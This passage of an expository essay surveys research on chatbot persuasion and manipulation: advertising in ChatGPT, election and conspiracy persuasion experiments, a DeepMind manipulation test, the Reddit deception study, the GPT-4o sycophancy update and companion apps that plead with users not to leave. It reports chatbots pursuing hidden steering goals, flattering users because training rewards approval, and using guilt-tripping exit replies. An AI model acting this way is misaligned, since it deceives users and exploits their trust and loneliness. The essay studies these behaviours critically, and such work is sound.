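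The seller wants to profit in all three cases, so profit doesn't distinguish them. The runner's interest in running gives him a reason to buy the shoes. The teenager's insecurity makes her easier to sell to without making the product any better for her, and the traveller's need only lets the seller charge more for something she would have bought anyway.

### Advertising in and around chatbots

Microsoft put advertisements in its chatbot in 2023, and Google began adding them to its AI-written search summaries in 2024. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose advertisements on its other services.

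OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By the end of August, they were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company presents advertising as a way to pay for the free version. In October, it said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which by then covered 89 countries. It was also testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026).

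OpenAI promises to label advertisements clearly and says that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also tries to keep them out of conversations where people are emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). But the conversation does affect which advertisements users see. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains that a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation before an auction. Someone planning a kitchen might therefore see an advertisement for tiles without typing "tiles".

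Keeping advertisements separate from answers matters because people may not notice them otherwise. Meguellati and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which people often missed personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's replies. When the researchers disclosed the advertisements, people trusted the chatbot less. A company that sells advertising therefore has a short-term reason to make advertisements hard to tell apart from answers, although it has a long-term reason to keep them distinct.

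The promise about vulnerable users is harder to keep. A system can withhold an advertisement from someone in distress only if it can detect the distress, and the same ability could be used to find people who are easy to sell to. WeightWatchers was one of the early advertisers. An advertisement for a diet programme might suit someone comparing meal plans but harm someone with an eating disorder, and the first few questions these two users ask could be very similar.

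A labelled advertisement beside an honest answer does little to damage users' reasoning or pressure them. It is partly hidden, because users can see the advertisement but not which of their remarks prompted it. How much it uses individual weaknesses depends mainly on how well the filter works. The conflict of interest is moderate as long as answers stay independent, and would become high if sales began to shape them.

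### The older dispute about autonomy

Philosophers argued about whether advertising manipulates people long before advertisers could target individuals. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to people attacked by demons that made them crave silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. He thought that if companies create the desires they satisfy, satisfying those desires does people less good than it seems to.

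Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy. Almost all our desires, including our tastes in music and food, come from outside us. On his view, a desire that an advertisement produced can still be a person's own if, on reflection, she is content to have it. A man who buys hair dye because an advertisement made him want to look younger may be happy to want that.

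Roger Crisp disagreed in 1987. He argued that persuasive advertising, which links a product to something like sex or status instead of giving information about it, can override autonomy by producing desires in ways people don't notice and would reject if they did. People want to be free of manipulation as well as to have nice things, and being content with a desire proves little if they don't know where it came from.

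Crisp's test distinguishes the runner's case from the teenager's. The runner would probably still want the shoes if he learned exactly why he saw them, but the teenager might not want the cosmetics if she learned that she was shown the advertisement because she felt worthless. The traveller would still want her flight, so Crisp's argument cannot explain what is wrong with the price.

Arrington's claim that manipulation is rare depends partly on evidence, and Michael Phillips gathered a good deal of it in 1997. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its power over consumers. Modern experiments mostly support him, since even the best result for beauty products was one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. But that average doesn't show who the buyers were. A system that targets the people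 most likely to respond could have a tiny effect on the public as a whole and a large one on a few people with a particular weakness, such as problem gamblers who see advertisements for online casinos.

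## Chatbots that argue for a position

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can respond to a person's objections. Researchers have tested persuasive chatbots on more than 90,000 people. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate their agreement again. The average change is usually between 2 and 15 points.

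### Debates with and without personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in online debates of about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

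When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Without the details, the odds were 21.9% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the details.

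The original paper concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was not statistically significant (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04). GPT-4 with personal data beat human debaters, but the experiment doesn't establish that the data made it more persuasive, and it measured opinions only right after the debate.

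A much larger study suggests that using personal data makes chatbots only slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. They tried three kinds of personalisation, including giving the model each participant's explanation of their opinion. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

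### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies. Models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Framing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

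Conversations with a chatbot were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36–42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

The researchers also trained a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 draft replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The method uses the learning loop described earlier, with a change of opinion as the reward instead of a click.

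The more persuasive methods also tended to make the chatbots less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

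The false claims seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Chatbots may make false claims because they run out of true ones when they have to produce 25 claims in nine minutes.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots before three national elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points, and about a third of that effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Effects on how people said they would vote were larger in Canada and Poland:

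| Country | Candidate | Gain in people who said they would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures compare people whose chatbot supported the candidate with people whose chatbot supported the rival, so each combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. When the Canadian chatbots were told to avoid facts and evidence, the gain for Poilievre fell from 9.8 points to about 3. The same instruction made no clear difference to votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate.

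Vargiu and Nai estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts votes by less than one percentage point. But participants in the chatbot experiments had agreed to talk about politics, whereas many voters would close the chat window. According to Nature Asia, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts.

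### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain it to GPT-4, which then argued against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought such beliefs met emotional or social needs and that evidence would hardly affect them.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, a standard conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points. The reduction was only 3.8 points when the chatbot tried to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference (9.1 points), and neither did asking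 the chatbot to inform rather than persuade (11.6 points). These comparisons could only have detected differences of about half the effect or more.

Deference to a machine doesn't seem to explain the result either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the result held when people thought they were talking to a human. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) extends the result to theories about recent events, which have few well-researched rebuttals so far.

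In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage when chatbots persuade with evidence. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had almost as large an effect in both directions. People rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

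The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to change someone's mind completely, and it had much more effect on what people said they would post online. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before.

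Newer models differed greatly when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Companies can evidently build models that resist such instructions, but not all of them had done so.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation in particular in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind project. They tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

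Participants first gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- *Explicit steering.* The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The chatbot had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent information.
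- *Control.* There was no chatbot. Participants turned over cards with arguments for one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or committing some of their payment to a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. At the end, the researchers explained that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

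| Subject | Chatbots compared with cards | Effect of explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots changed more opinions and won more petition signatures | No significant difference from non-explicit steering |
| Finance | Both changed more opinions and led more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing opinions, with no other significant difference |
| Health | Non-explicit steering strengthened fewer opinions than the cards | Reversed more opinions than the cards or non-explicit steering |

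The cards also argued for only one side, so the results show how much a chatbot adds to something like a leaflet, not its total influence. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they appeared to contain other users' reviews. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so tests in one country may not predict results in another well.

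The researchers also had a language model check the chatbots' replies about public policy for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, maligning other people, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two chatbots changed opinions on policy about equally well.

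The individual cues had no consistent relationship with persuasion either. People were persuaded less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where the chatbot made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

Counting manipulative cues is therefore an unreliable way to predict how much people will change their minds. One likely reason is that facts and arguments cause most of the change, as in the other experiments, and the results also include people who changed their minds for good reasons. A safety test based only on cues would rate the non-explicit chatbot as much safer, although it had a hidden goal and changed about as many opinions on policy. Akbulut and colleagues still think the cues matter, because they consider subverting someone's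 reasoning harmful even when it fails.

### Hidden aims and visible personalisation

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as investing and loneliness. Some versions of the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful, such as making the person more dependent on AI, or beneficial. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation didn't match how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3–0.5 between predicted and actual change.

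Exposing a chatbot's hidden aim can protect people from manipulation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained what aim those tactics might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

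Disclosure had little effect in the conspiracy experiments, probably because it told people that the chatbot would argue against their belief. Knowing this gives people little reason to doubt its facts, unlike knowing that it is meant to sell them something. Smith and colleagues did not test their interface on an honest chatbot, so the interface could also make people reject good advice. A real product would need a way to discover aims that companies have reason to conceal.

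Personalised arguments may sway people even when they notice the personalisation. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising drug company stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. For half of them, the chatbot framed its arguments around their values and circumstances. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. People noticed the personalisation and said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the chatbot as any more correct or trustworthy.

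This effect looks much larger than the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for political opinions. Personal values may matter more when there is no right answer, since a cautious investor and a bold one can reasonably prefer different stocks. But the researchers had assigned the chatbot's recommended ranking in advance, without regard to the participant, so it would have told a cautious investor that any ranking it was assigned suited her values.

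### The Reddit experiment

University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025. Unlike the participants in the experiments described so far, nobody in this one had agreed to take part. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a language model first inferred the other user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

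The researchers reported in a draft paper that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. Personalised comments succeeded about 18% of the time and generic ones about 17%, so personal data again seems to have added little. The comparison with humans is rough, because many people on the forum write short or careless comments. After protests, the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

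The forum's moderators told users about the experiment in April 2025. They objected that nobody had consented, that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and that users had come to talk to other humans. Many users were especially angry about the invented traumas. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that the public needed to know about the danger. The moderators answered that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people without their consent. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the experiment, and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher.

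The false identities also affected what the experiment measured, because a user persuaded by a counsellor's experience with patients was relying on made-up evidence.

### Is a very persuasive chatbot a manipulator?

Whether a chatbot that relies on facts and arguments is manipulative depends largely on how it selects its facts and what it conceals. It may seem less manipulative than an advertisement aimed at someone's insecurity, because rational persuasion uses facts and arguments. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new tram line, and a chatbot discusses the plan with residents.

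**A true but one-sided case.** Suppose there are 20 relevant facts, 8 for the tram and 12 against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds that the tram would benefit the town, and each fact against halves them. A resident who starts at even odds and hears all 20 should end at odds of 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If the chatbot tells her only 6 of the favourable facts, she will end at 64 to 1, or more than 98%. Everything it told her is true, and her only mistake is to assume that the selection was fair.

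*Paltering* means misleading people with true statements. GPT-4o seems to have done this when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories using accurate claims. It still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points, although only about 6% of its claims were clearly false.

Campaigners and trial lawyers also present one side. Their audience knows this and normally hears from the other side too, so a chatbot that openly campaigns for the tram need not be manipulative. It is manipulative if it presents itself as a neutral adviser while leaving out the 12 objections, because it then relies on the resident's mistaken belief that its advice is neutral. A language model can also find six supporting facts for almost any proposal, so the fact that it found six for the tram is very little evidence that the tram is a good idea.

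If someone instructs the chatbot to cite an invented study of tram passengers, that person is deceiving the residents. But if the chatbot accurately reports the best available forecast, and the forecast later turns out to be wrong, nobody has manipulated the residents, even though they hold a false belief.

Residents can't tell these cases apart by how convincing the chatbot sounds, since people in the conspiracy experiments found the arguments for mostly false theories stronger. A chatbot trained to be persuasive falls between the two. Nobody tells it to lie, but its training rewards it for changing minds rather than for being accurate. This closely fits Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence, which would apply even when the chatbot's claims happened to be true.

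**A true case with an undisclosed sponsor.** Suppose the evidence favours the tram and the chatbot presents both sides accurately, but the company that would build the tram is secretly paying for the chatbot. A resident who votes for the tram has good reasons, but she can't check every fact herself, and who paid for the chatbot affects how far she should trust it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a chatbot less persuasive when they think it is biased, so a sponsor has a reason to stay hidden.

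If she learned about the sponsor, checked the facts and still supported the tram, the payment would not have distorted her view. But the secrecy would still have denied her the chance to decide how much to check. Sponsorship can also distort the wider debate even if no conversation is misleading, because the tram company can afford a chatbot and supporters of a better bus service may not be able to.

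| Measure | One-sided case from an open campaigner | Invented evidence | Balanced case with a hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness | Middle | High | High |
| Damage to reasoning | Middle | High | Low |
| Pressure | Low | Low | Low |
| Use of individual weakness | Low | Low | Low |
| Conflict of interest | Middle | High | High |
| Depth of change | Middle | Middle | Middle |

The low grades for individual weakness apply to chatbots that answer people's objections without exploiting their fears or loneliness. Depth gets a middle grade because these conversations mainly change beliefs, and in the political experiments more than half of the effect had disappeared after a month. If a person talks to the same chatbot every day, new conversations may renew the effect before it fades.

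## Assistants and companions that adapt to please the user

Many chatbots show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or bad for the user. It occurs in general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in *companion apps* such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer a friend, a partner or a fictional character to talk to.

Being pleasant, being relied on and being hard to leave are different properties, though critics of these products often conflate them. A chatbot that tells good jokes is pleasant, but few people depend on it. Someone with diabetes may rely every day on a dull program that calculates insulin doses. Experiments on companion apps have found that people can have trouble leaving a chatbot they aren't enjoying.

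### Approval, memory and persona

Training on users' approval can make a model more agreeable to everyone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has a model write answers to a prompt, rates them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make the highly rated ones more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, much as the weights in a feed's formula affect what people see.

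Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The figures are invented:

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total reward if approval has a weight of 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| Total reward if approval has a weight of 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

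When the weight on approval is above 0.5, training favours flattery. All users get the same model, but it has learned to agree with whoever is typing, so if two sisters quarrel, it could tell each that the other is to blame. A model that could identify which users reward flattery would gain by flattering only those users.

Memory can let an assistant tailor its agreement to each user. The app stores a summary of earlier conversations and adds it to the text the model reads before it answers. If the summary records that a user thinks her sister is selfish, the model can take her side before she has described their latest argument. There is little evidence that this happens often. OpenAI has seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it broadly increases sycophancy.

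A *persona* is a character or manner that the model adopts, such as a cheerful coach or a devoted boyfriend. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, distinguishes customisation, which the user specifies, from adaptation, which the system starts. Choosing a persona is customisation, while memory often works without the user asking for it. Users who ask for an adoring companion know why it is adoring, but they may mistake an assistant's agreement for an independent view if it has gradually picked up their opinions.

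### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the new answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

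The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the restaurant example, this would be like raising the weight on approval. The thumbs data are a likely but unproven cause, because OpenAI called this an early assessment and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

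The standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on signs of approval such as thumbs-ups, and the update had trained the model to win approval.

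By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Because the company withdrew the whole update, the return to normal doesn't show which change caused the problem. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch if the model behaved badly. It also planned to offer a choice of personalities, which gives users more control but also lets people who enjoy flattery ask for it.

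### Advice after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

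The Decoder describes someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and found it unfortunate that the park had no bins. Companies have since replaced many of the models in the study, so newer ones may do better or worse.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined they were someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o. The table shows how people who received approval differed from those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

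| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed adviser | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. A warm, informal tone did not significantly change people's judgements, so a friendly persona may matter less than the verdict. People trusted the advice less when they thought it came from a machine, but it influenced them about as much.

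Participants were randomly assigned a reply, so the replies did cause the differences. But the experiment compared approval with disapproval, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from scolding. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the instructions for the real quarrels. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Neither version was designed to give honest advice. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

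No one established who was at fault in the real quarrels either, and a person who did nothing wrong may have no reason to apologise. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of harm because the forum had at least judged the person to be in the wrong.

Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% better and said they were more likely to return for advice. The researchers did not track whether participants returned, so this is closer to finding the chatbot pleasant than to relying on it, despite the word "dependence" in the paper's title.

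### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for reliance by using language models to screen and classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic. The team searched for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user let Claude decide what was right or make personal choices. In one pattern, users asked what to text a romantic interest, seemed to send Claude's wording unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than a hundred times.

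A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other severe risks were rarer. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had actually acted against their own values, and some who had sent messages written by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true figure may be higher, since people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

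Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to other conversations. That fits OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that Claude caused the problem. Someone who already suspects a plot may look for confirmation, and find it elsewhere if Claude refuses to give it.

The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% came within one step of a human's rating, but the scale had only four steps. Deferring isn't always a mistake, since patients reasonably defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users may want to defer.

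In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent, so loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more.

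Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The random assignment supports some narrower conclusions. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with a free choice, but also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, so loneliness and dependence don't always rise together. Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group. That comparison is less secure because the voices also made people talk for longer, with an average of 6.2 minutes a day for the expressive voice and 4.4 for text, and adjusting for time loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

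*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial of chatbot memory in which 992 people asked a chatbot for advice about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third.

All three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the days passed, and personalisation made no detectable difference to these changes. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts. Participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking people, but those in the questionnaire group did not.

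Memory seemed to make people disclose more. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without personalisation. In a final task, the memory group also accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones.

Random assignment supports these claims about memory, but not the claim that repeated use itself made people feel closer, because every group had the same five sessions and nobody went without a chatbot. The memory also had only five days to build up, whereas a companion app might keep a record of someone's confidences for years.

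### When users say goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertisements, so they gain when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four pairs of messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye themselves. They did this 200 times on each app.

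Replies counted as manipulative if, for example, they made the user feel guilty for leaving, hinted at something the user would miss, or refused to let the user go. The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

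The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment and said goodbye when told to.

| Companion's reply | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| It "grabs" the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
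| It complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing", and anger helped explain the extra messages they sent after manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply again kept people talking, although they expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got a neutral goodbye. The reply worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations.

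The experiments show that these replies can delay someone's exit, usually by a minute or so. They can't show what happens to a lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year, for whom guilt might matter more. The participants also hadn't decided for themselves to leave. The audit shows what the apps did, but not whether the replies came from a designer's instructions or from training.

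Bad publicity may not solve the problem. When 1,137 other people read the replies, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to give up the app. The most effective reply, "one more thing", did not, so it carried the least commercial risk.

### "I'll miss you"

Leila asks a companion app for a sad story. She plays a sailor about to leave for a year, and the app plays her brother, who tells her he'll miss her. She chose the scene and can end it whenever she likes.

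At midnight she types that she has to log off and sleep. The companion replies that it will miss her and begs her to stay a little longer. The words are nearly the same, but now they affect her own evening instead of the sailor's voyage. If she stays because she pictures the companion waiting for her, she is mistaken, because the model doesn't run between her messages.

An app company could object that fiction and reality are hard to separate, and that some of the coercive replies may have come from a possessive character staying in role, since De Freitas and colleagues picked popular characters at random on three of the six apps. But the goodbyes were plain statements such as "I think I'll log off now", and a character can stay in role and still let the user go, for example by replying, "I'll miss you. Sleep well." That reply keeps the affection that may make the companion pleasant, without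 the plea that makes it harder to leave. Reliance is a separate matter. If Leila can't sleep without a nightly conversation, she relies on the companion even if it always lets her go at once.

| Measure | Flattering advice about a quarrel | The line in Leila's story | The plea when she logs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiddenness | High | Low | Middle |
| Damage to reasoning | Middle | Low | Middle |
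| Pressure | Low | Low | Middle |
| Use of individual weakness | Middle | Low | Middle |
| Conflict of interest | Middle | Middle | High |
| Depth of change | Middle | Low | Low |

Flattering advice is well hidden because people don't recognise it as flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Flattering advice damages users' reasoning more when they were in the wrong. The app's plea would make heavy use of Leila's weakness if it drew on a stored record of her loneliness, and its effect would be deeper if late nights became a habit.

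### Comfort and the charge of paternalism

Defenders of companions can point to the comfort they bring outside the severe cases that have led to lawsuits. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving. Critics may take that reaction as a sign of dependence and defenders as proof that the users had lost something valuable, and both could be right.

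Defenders can add that many users know what they have chosen. Nobody proposes to stop people from enjoying sentimental novels or keeping friends who flatter them. A critic who wants to ban affectionate AI companions has to explain why a company or a government should decide what comfort an adult may have.

This is a strong argument against banning warmth, but it does little to justify the midnight plea or sycophantic advice. Leila has said she wants to sleep, so letting her go respects her choice, and users can't knowingly choose flattery that they mistake for an honest opinion.

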